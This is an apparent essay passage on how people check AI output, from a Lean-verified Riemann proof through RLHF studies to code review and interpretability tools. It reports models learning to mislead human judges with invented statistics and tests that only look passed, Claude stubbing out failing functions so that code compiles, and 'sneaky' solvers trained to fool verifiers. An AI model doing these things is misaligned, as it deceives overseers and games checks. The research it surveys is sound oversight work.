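Alpöge admits in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reports. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of such symmetrical functions, as one subject he hasn't mastered. He had also tried to write an account in ordinary mathematical language. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes his footnote about it: "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." The page counts in press reports refer to this draft, which he didn't publish because he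 thought it unreadable. At 50 pages a day, it would take nearly 14 years to read.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out in a blog post eight days before the announcement.

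| What could be wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't Riemann's | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves something else | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
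| The proof exploits a flaw in Lean | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers examined the exported proof, isolated from any malicious code |

Several days later, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the formal statement was the real problem. The joint statement shows that this was wrong. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. A number theorist can read this in a minute, though she also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the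 zeta function.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, carried out some of the most detailed checks. He compiled every file, and according to Head Topics, an independent checker called nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took a little over three minutes. With a third checker, five files initially reached a limit on computing steps but passed when he raised it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

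Tymoczko could still say that all of this is evidence from experience. Mathematicians have to believe that the computers ran properly and that the checkers don't share a flaw. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, but that proof relies on set theory. Still, the remaining doubt is much smaller than the doubt twelve expert readers had about the Kepler conjecture. Mathematicians also don't have to trust Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks. Buzzard, who helped verify the theorem, says in an article carried by Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is", but mathematicians are still justified in believing the theorem.

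Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### When the paper and the code don't match

OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven problems on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's result was that a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were still debating whether this answered the original question. Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI published a paper as well as Lean code, so people might be able to read the paper and rely on the Lean check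 for assurance that it is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that Lean can accept an AI's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. In one example, a user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a correct proof of the theorem, which was true, but it used the factors (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead of the user's, so Lean accepted it without checking the user's argument.

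Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the code in OpenAI's work too. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. The paper and the code also use different methods to bound the same integral involving pressure, and the resulting bounds differ.

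These mismatches arise because an AI system uses the paper as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. The system doesn't have to preserve the paper's reasoning, and must depart from it where the paper contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, so a person can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as they did themselves, although they found the work delicate and very slow.

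None of this implies that OpenAI's theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct, and Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked the one in the code but not the one that people can read.

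Anthropic had done more to connect the two in August, after Claude produced a smaller result about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague examined the work and how it related to earlier results, while Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version. People had therefore studied the argument and didn't have to rely on the code to trust it.

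Outsiders cannot yet check the proof announced for a third Millennium problem. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles and forces, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decides what to do with it. This could save mathematicians from spending months on a flawed argument, but it also prevents them from helping to find any flaws. A team could survey 1,147 pages far more easily than 17 million lines. For now, everyone outside OpenAI and the committee has to rely on OpenAI's word, as the Martians relied on Simon's.

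### Theorems that were waiting for Riemann

An unread proof can settle more than its own theorem. Hundreds of existing results rest on the assumption that Riemann was right, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

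Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, li(x) is a standard estimate of that number, and the π on the right is 3.14159. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and Schoenfeld's formula limits the error to about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,262, which people already knew from counting the primes. But the formula also covers numbers far too large for any computer to count up to, and it is no longer conditional.

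*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that people using Lean could write "sorry" in place of a proof of the hypothesis and then rigorously formalise any result that depends on it. They can now replace that word with a reference to Alpöge's theorem. No one has to know how his proof works to do this, just as an engineer could connect the flood alarm to the gate without knowing what the network's memory cells do.

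The generalised version settles other results. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that repeats a calculation with different starting numbers, called bases. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, any number n that isn't prime will fail the test for some base below 2(ln n)². A proof of the hypothesis therefore guarantees that trying every base below that limit gives the right answer. For a 300-digit number, that is fewer than a million bases. The practical gain is small, since programs usually try a few random bases and accept a tiny chance of error, and a slower method already gave certainty without the hypothesis.

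Anyone using a conditional result has to know exactly which hypothesis it needs. According to unwire.hk, the verified proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, which is enough for Miller's test, but doesn't cover all the more general L-functions. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture of Emil Artin's by assuming the hypothesis for some of those more general functions, so his result is still conditional. Artin's conjecture implies that there are infinitely many primes p, such as 7, for which the decimal digits of 1/p repeat only after p − 1 places. Alpöge expects his proof to be extended with more time. If mathematicians understood the proof, they could probably judge better how far it will extend.

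### What mathematicians still want to know

Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, so confirming it taught them less than one might expect. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the New York Times on the day of the announcement that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. But Hindustan Times reports that he also said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who thinks the question "why?" is the object of mathematics and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". He is right about what mathematicians have learned from the proof so far, but the reasons may well be somewhere in the code.

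People often learn more from a proof they understand than from the theorem it proves. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that proofs turn observed patterns into general principles and show which conditions a conclusion depends on. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, compared the benefits of a proof that is both correct and understood to a Rosetta Stone, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like Riemann's partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Nobody knows yet whether Claude's proof contains either. Jonathan Keating at Oxford thought at first glance that it used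 "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, which had turned out to rely on many familiar ones.

Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Unlike Claude's proof, these theorems had an author who understood them, but Thurston thought people left partly because he had written for experts and hadn't passed on the way of thinking that led to his proofs. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort on explaining the background, and many others joined in. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a correct proof can discourage research if nobody can learn from it.

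Some reuse is possible before anyone understands a proof in full. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several cases that began with formal proofs published by OpenAI. A mathematician named Murphy used a theorem about where the zeta function has no zeros to prove further results in number theory, which required only the theorem and not an understanding of its proof. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam each extended a result on fast matrix multiplication from complex numbers to arbitrary fields, which are number systems where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Adapting a proof in this way requires a person or a program to examine it and find every step that relies on a special property of complex numbers.

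How much mathematicians can learn from a proof none of them has understood depends on why it is hard to understand. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises an interview with Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, recorded before the announcement. Litt said a proof might be badly explained, or so complex that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. He thought a proof that complex would make mathematicians more confident of something they already believed but otherwise change little in their lives. If there was some prospect of understanding the proof, he thought many of them would try, and that AI could help.

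Alpöge's proof looks more like a badly explained one, although it is early to say. He wrote on 24 November that the code "is full of garbage", that he should have cleaned it up before posting it, and that most of the argument would be unnecessary once someone found a simpler route. The unpublished draft supports him. It had about one page for every 70 lines of code, so it was hardly shorter than the code. Its *de Bruijn factor*, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of its human version (Computational Complexity, 2026), was therefore just above 1. A writer who understood the argument would have condensed it much more.

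The four-colour theorem gives less reason for optimism. Others have since cut Appel and Haken's list to 633 arrangements, which reduces the computer's work but doesn't explain why four colours are enough. According to Tao, there is still no conceptually clear proof after half a century.

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published when he did. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release garbled and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. Borrowing Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof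 and taken it down, and had never pretended to be its author in the usual way. Calegari added that mathematicians could now start working on the hypothesis.

Conrad and Granville fairly complain that other people now have to work through code that its own author calls garbage. But Alpöge said openly what he didn't understand, and releasing the code let others confirm the theorem within a day. If he had kept it until he understood everything, they would have had to wait, as they are waiting for the Yang–Mills proof. Calegari has the stronger argument, though spending a few more weeks removing unnecessary code would have done little harm.

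People also disagree about whether such an object should be called a proof. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said before the announcement that he wouldn't consider 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean code a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for himself. Lean's creator, de Moura, said of the same hypothetical case that a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody could understand it at first, provided that several kernels agreed. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) accepts that Lean-verified proofs have a place, but argues that anything valuable in them becomes mathematics only after people have extracted it, criticised it and fitted it into what they understand. These views are closer than they sound, because de Moura is talking about whether the theorem is true, and the others about what mathematicians do with it afterwards.

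Another manuscript, released on the same day as Alpöge's note, is nearly the opposite case. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on his own proof of the hypothesis, and his draft is more than 900 pages long. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reproduces the New York Times report. Masullo said it was not ready to submit. He can explain his reasoning, but nobody can yet be sure that it is correct. If it is, mathematicians may learn more from it about why the hypothesis is true than they have so far from Claude's code, even though it would not be the first proof.

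Work on a readable version of the Claude proof has begun. Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly, and Rubinstein has published a draft that explains some of its methods. De Moura suggests dividing the code into parts and studying them one at a time. The files average about 99 lines, so each part can be short, but someone still has to work out which of the 175,187 matter. Lean projects often have what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a blueprint, a map of the statements in a proof and how they depend on each other. People usually draw up the blueprint before writing the code, but here they have to reconstruct it from the code.

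Formalisation has helped a mathematician understand his own proof before. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help in checking a theorem in Lean because, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reports, the argument had so many interacting parts that he wasn't certain of it. He later wrote that the project had taught him what made the proof work. But people did that formalisation, and Scholze answered their questions as they worked. Alpöge will be able to answer only some of the questions from people who study his code.

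Whatever they write will be a new text, which Lean's check of the code won't cover. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, a readable account could contain mistakes or describe a different argument, even though the theorem is certainly true. Mathematicians will have to check the account by reading it.

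## What must a person understand in order to check an output?

A mathematician who checks a readable account of Claude's proof must follow its reasoning. Most people check AI output in easier ways, such as running a program to see whether it works. These ways differ widely in how much a person must understand, but all of them require knowing the *specification*, the statement of what the output must be or do.

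### Five ways to check

Suppose the river town asks an AI system for a program that sends a warning whenever the river rises by more than 50 centimetres in a day. The least demanding check is for a clerk to feed the program old river levels that include a rise of 60 centimetres in a day and see whether it sends a warning. She doesn't have to read any code, but she has to know that these levels call for a warning and make sure that the test ran.

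Comparing the program's warnings with measured outcomes takes a little more knowledge. After a winter, the clerk can check the warnings against readings from the gauge at the old bridge. She has to know what the gauge measures, whether it was working and how large a disagreement has to be to matter. The comparison can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but perhaps only after someone's house has flooded.

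The AI system's output might also give 50 centimetres as the right limit and cite an engineering report. To check this evidence, the clerk has to find the report, understand it and decide whether it supports the limit. The report could be about a different river, or it could retract the claim later on.

If the system instead derives the limit from the shape of the valley, somebody has to follow the reasoning, probably a hydrologist. She must know enough to notice a wrong step and also a missing one, which is harder to spot. She still doesn't need process understanding. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call an output *legible* if people can understand it well enough to spot any errors, and they distinguish this from explaining how the model reasoned. A model could reach the right limit through strange reasoning and then write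 a sound argument for it.

The most demanding check is to reconstruct the result. The hydrologist puts the system's answer aside, works out the limit herself and compares the two. If they match, that is strong evidence that the system's answer is right, unless both relied on the same faulty data. But she has to be able to do the whole job, so the town saves little by using AI unless she reconstructs only a small sample of its answers.

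The clerk needs far less knowledge than the hydrologist, but both have to know what the town wants. An AI system could write the specification too, and might do it better than the mayor. Somebody would then have to check the specification against what the town wants, and she couldn't settle that by consulting another document. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2026) also begins its procedure for auditing AI output by defining the requirement, and tries the output in practice only later.

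A specification can easily leave out a requirement. Someone who wants a program to sort numbers might require only that the numbers in its output are in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and a person can notice that this requirement is missing without knowing how any sorting program works.

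### Why checking is often easier than producing

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, one could divide it by each prime number in turn, and the 23rd prime, 83, is the first that works. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

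The person who checks the factors needs the right specification, but she doesn't need to know how anyone found them. If she wants factors greater than 1, she has to specify that, because 1 × 8,051 also equals 8,051.

In computer science, *NP* is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether computers can also solve all of them quickly is another of the Millennium Prize Problems. Kirchner and colleagues note that many proposals for supervising advanced AI assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

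What a person must understand to check an output depends on the claim being checked. Suppose a program produces a delivery route through 20 towns. A driver can check that it is under 500 kilometres long by adding up the distances. Checking that no shorter route exists means ruling out all the alternatives, and 20 towns allow about 61 quadrillion round trips. Good software can rule most of them out in large groups, but nobody knows a quick check that works for every claim that a route is the shortest.

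"This program has no bugs" is a claim of the same kind. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and each test tries one of them. A formal proof could cover them all, as Lean's check of the Riemann proof covered every zero, but few programs have one. Reviewers of ordinary software therefore rely on a mix of testing and reading the code.

### When judges can't tell right from convincing

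People who can't check every part of an output judge it partly by how it looks. This matters for training too, because developers have often trained chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate some outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain errors, the chatbot can keep making those errors and still get high ratings.

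Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with models that are small and old by today's standards. Thirty-five people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading a model's argument for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after training. The question-answering task has two sets of results because the researchers trained one model on ratings of arguments like these and another on general chatbot ratings.

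| Task | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but judges approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. Some of them believed invented statistics that a model presented as evidence, even though they had the passage in front of them.

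Wen and colleagues trained the model using tests, without human ratings. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem because students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model then produced wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, though it had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs usually failed the student's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so the students depended more on testing. In one example, a readable program passed 58% of the benchmark's full set of tests, and a judge could easily find its mistake. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 27% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote.

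Ten students are a small group, and professionals with more time might have done better. But the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from training models against a weak check, which favors outputs that pass checks of that kind.

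Training a model for correctness can also make its output harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem several times in one long text, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

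Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, hoping that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check. They wanted the verifier to accept the large model's correct solutions and reject every incorrect one, including those meant to fool it. So they trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles.

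The contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end of training, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before it and more often correct. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The method worked with verifiers that had about a thousandth of the solver's computing power, but not with a much smaller verifier or one as large as the solver. It also needed problems with known answers. It may be possible to avoid the loss by letting a model solve a problem in any way and then having it write a separate solution for the reader.

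Both experiments used artificial tasks and strict time limits. Programmers now face the same difficulty at work, with newer models and much longer outputs.

### What tests catch and miss

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system proposes a change to the code, called a *pull request* (PR), and the benchmark counts it as a success if it passes the project's tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these results with the judgement of people who maintain the projects in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR allowed for some inconsistency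 in their decisions.

The Decoder reports that many of the rejected changes didn't fix the underlying problem, so the maintainers' objections were not only about style. METR warns against concluding that AI systems can't do this work, because a human programmer could have revised a change after hearing the objections. The systems also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The more durable finding is that passing the tests meant much less than it appeared to.

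Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so an equally good solution may fail. The problem description, the fix and the tests don't always match either, because people worked out the details in long conversations. In such projects, only the maintainers know the full specification.

A gap in the specification is harder to notice when the same model writes both the program and its tests. Suppose the town wanted a warning if the river rises by more than 50 centimetres in any 24 hours, but the model takes "a day" to mean midnight to midnight. One night the river rises by 40 centimetres before midnight and another 40 after, and the program sends no warning. The model's tests would all still pass if they included only rises within one calendar day, or if they included a case like this one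 with "no warning" as the expected result.

Suppose the model misreads a requirement in 10% of tasks. If someone else writes the tests and independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time, the program and the tests share the mistake in 1% of tasks. If the model also writes the tests and always repeats its misreading, they share it in 10% of tasks. Real cases probably fall in between, since a badly worded requirement can confuse everyone.

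Tests written by the same model can still catch errors where the code doesn't match the model's interpretation of the task, but they are poor evidence that the interpretation is right. The clerk can make up for this without learning to program, by reading the test cases with their expected results and asking what happens if the river rises on both sides of midnight.

### A million lines that one engineer couldn't read

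Bun is a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had repeated memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would reject. Sumner estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year. With up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, it took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't neutral.

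The change added more than a million lines, far too many for Sumner to review himself. He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. They are written in TypeScript and check what Bun does, so they worked just as well on the new code. Because the tests existed before the translation, the copies of Claude that wrote the code didn't decide what counted as success. The old program served as a second, much more detailed specification. For every change, two more copies of Claude looked for errors without seeing the writer's reasoning, and they caught some in code that compiled and looked plausible.

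Sumner needed to know a lot about the work, but he didn't need to understand each line. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days, and none of it worked yet. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that had errors. These would have let the code compile but broken the program. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. Before accepting the finished code, he also confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped.

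All the tests passed, yet the account on Bun's website lists 19 known *regressions*, things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a line that checks a condition and also adds a file to a list. In Zig, the line runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the version developers use for debugging, so the released version never added the file. Another regression cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, because Claude had left a temporary number in the code. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

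Bun's developers have since fixed these errors and added *fuzzing*, in which a program runs the code on huge numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. Fuzzing had run parts of Bun 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. It needs very little specification, since nobody wants a program to crash, but without more specification it can't show whether a program that doesn't crash gives the right answer.

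Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the new code since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports the claim that the new code is in use. The translated Bun also fixes 128 bugs from the previous version. This makes a good case that people can rely on code that no one has read in full. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A team that asks for a new product has to work out the requirements itself.

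### When code outgrows its reviewers

Companies may produce more code than their reviewers can read, even though most never decide to stop reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. They did so in about ten months, and by then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

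| Measure | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, then out of every 100 pull requests, 11 had no human review and 39 had a written comment. For every 100 pull requests then, there are now 310, of which about 99 have no human review and 65 have a written comment. So reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review still grew about ninefold.

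He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI didn't have to undo a larger share of their work. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a security hole can go unnoticed for years and code that is hard to maintain may never need undoing. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically, with many new projects and no limit on spending, so other firms may see different results.

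Open-source projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who contributed the code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents to write the code, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

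A few companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some programmers reply that a person should still make the final decision to accept a change, while others would limit human review to certain matters. In the paper's survey, developers who used AI reviewers didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

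StrongDM's rule could be reasonable for a program with tests as thorough as Bun's and people who know exactly what it should do. METR's results suggest that few projects have such thorough tests, so the critics' policy of having people read selected changes is better in general. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can be accepted without a person reading them, and keeping track of the code that nobody has read. A company might accept a spelling correction once the tests pass, but have someone read any change to how it stores passwords.

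Somebody may also have to repair the code after the model that wrote it is no longer available. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) allows people to use opaque AI to make something, but requires that others can use, audit and justify the finished work without the model. The work should come with a record of how it was made, a statement of where it is valid and a rule for what to do when it fails. Bun could probably meet much of that standard, because its tests don't depend on Claude and Sumner finds the new code very similar to the old. A company would find it much harder if one model had written both its program and the tests, and nobody had read either.

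## Can another machine do the interpreting?

A company with a million lines of code that nobody has read could ask a second AI system to explain the code or look for mistakes. Researchers already use language models to describe what happens inside other models and to judge their outputs. In both cases, people rely on a second opaque system, and they need a reason to trust that one too.

### Explain, predict, score

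The hydrologists who found a snow cell in their network had to look for it themselves. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to automate that kind of search in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The Decoder summarises the method in three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activity at each word and writes a description, such as "words about snow". Next, GPT-4 uses only that description to predict the neuron's activity at each word of a passage. Finally, a program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity and gives a score, which is near 1 if the two rise and fall together and near 0 if they are unrelated.

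According to OpenAI's summary of the work, GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Only about one in 300 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than the ones people wrote.

Even a high score may reflect only a correlation. If a model described the hydrologists' snow cell as responding to cold, the description would predict the cell's activity quite well until a cold, dry winter. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons more strictly, checking whether each neuron responded to all texts about a concept and to no others, and whether it had any causal role in how GPT-2 handled the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal role that the descriptions implied. *Automatically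 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added ways to score descriptions that take less computation, including one that changes a component and looks at the effects.

### Turning internal states into sentences

Newer methods describe a model's whole state at one moment instead of a single neuron. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every word or piece of a word it processes.

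Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. On a task about hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the nearby text from an activation and answering from that text, so a correct answer may not show anything about how the model reasons.

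An oracle also needs someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction comes close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

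FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether the text is readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

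The descriptions have helped people find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some whose prompts had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation, which the reconstruction score could not have done.

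Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, can learn from descriptions of its own activations. They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions may mainly make up for the small model's limited ability to interpret text. NLAs are also not the best method for every task. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared ways of finding out what further training had changed in a model, and an older technique that needs no training of its own did better on average than both oracles and NLAs.

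### What the score establishes

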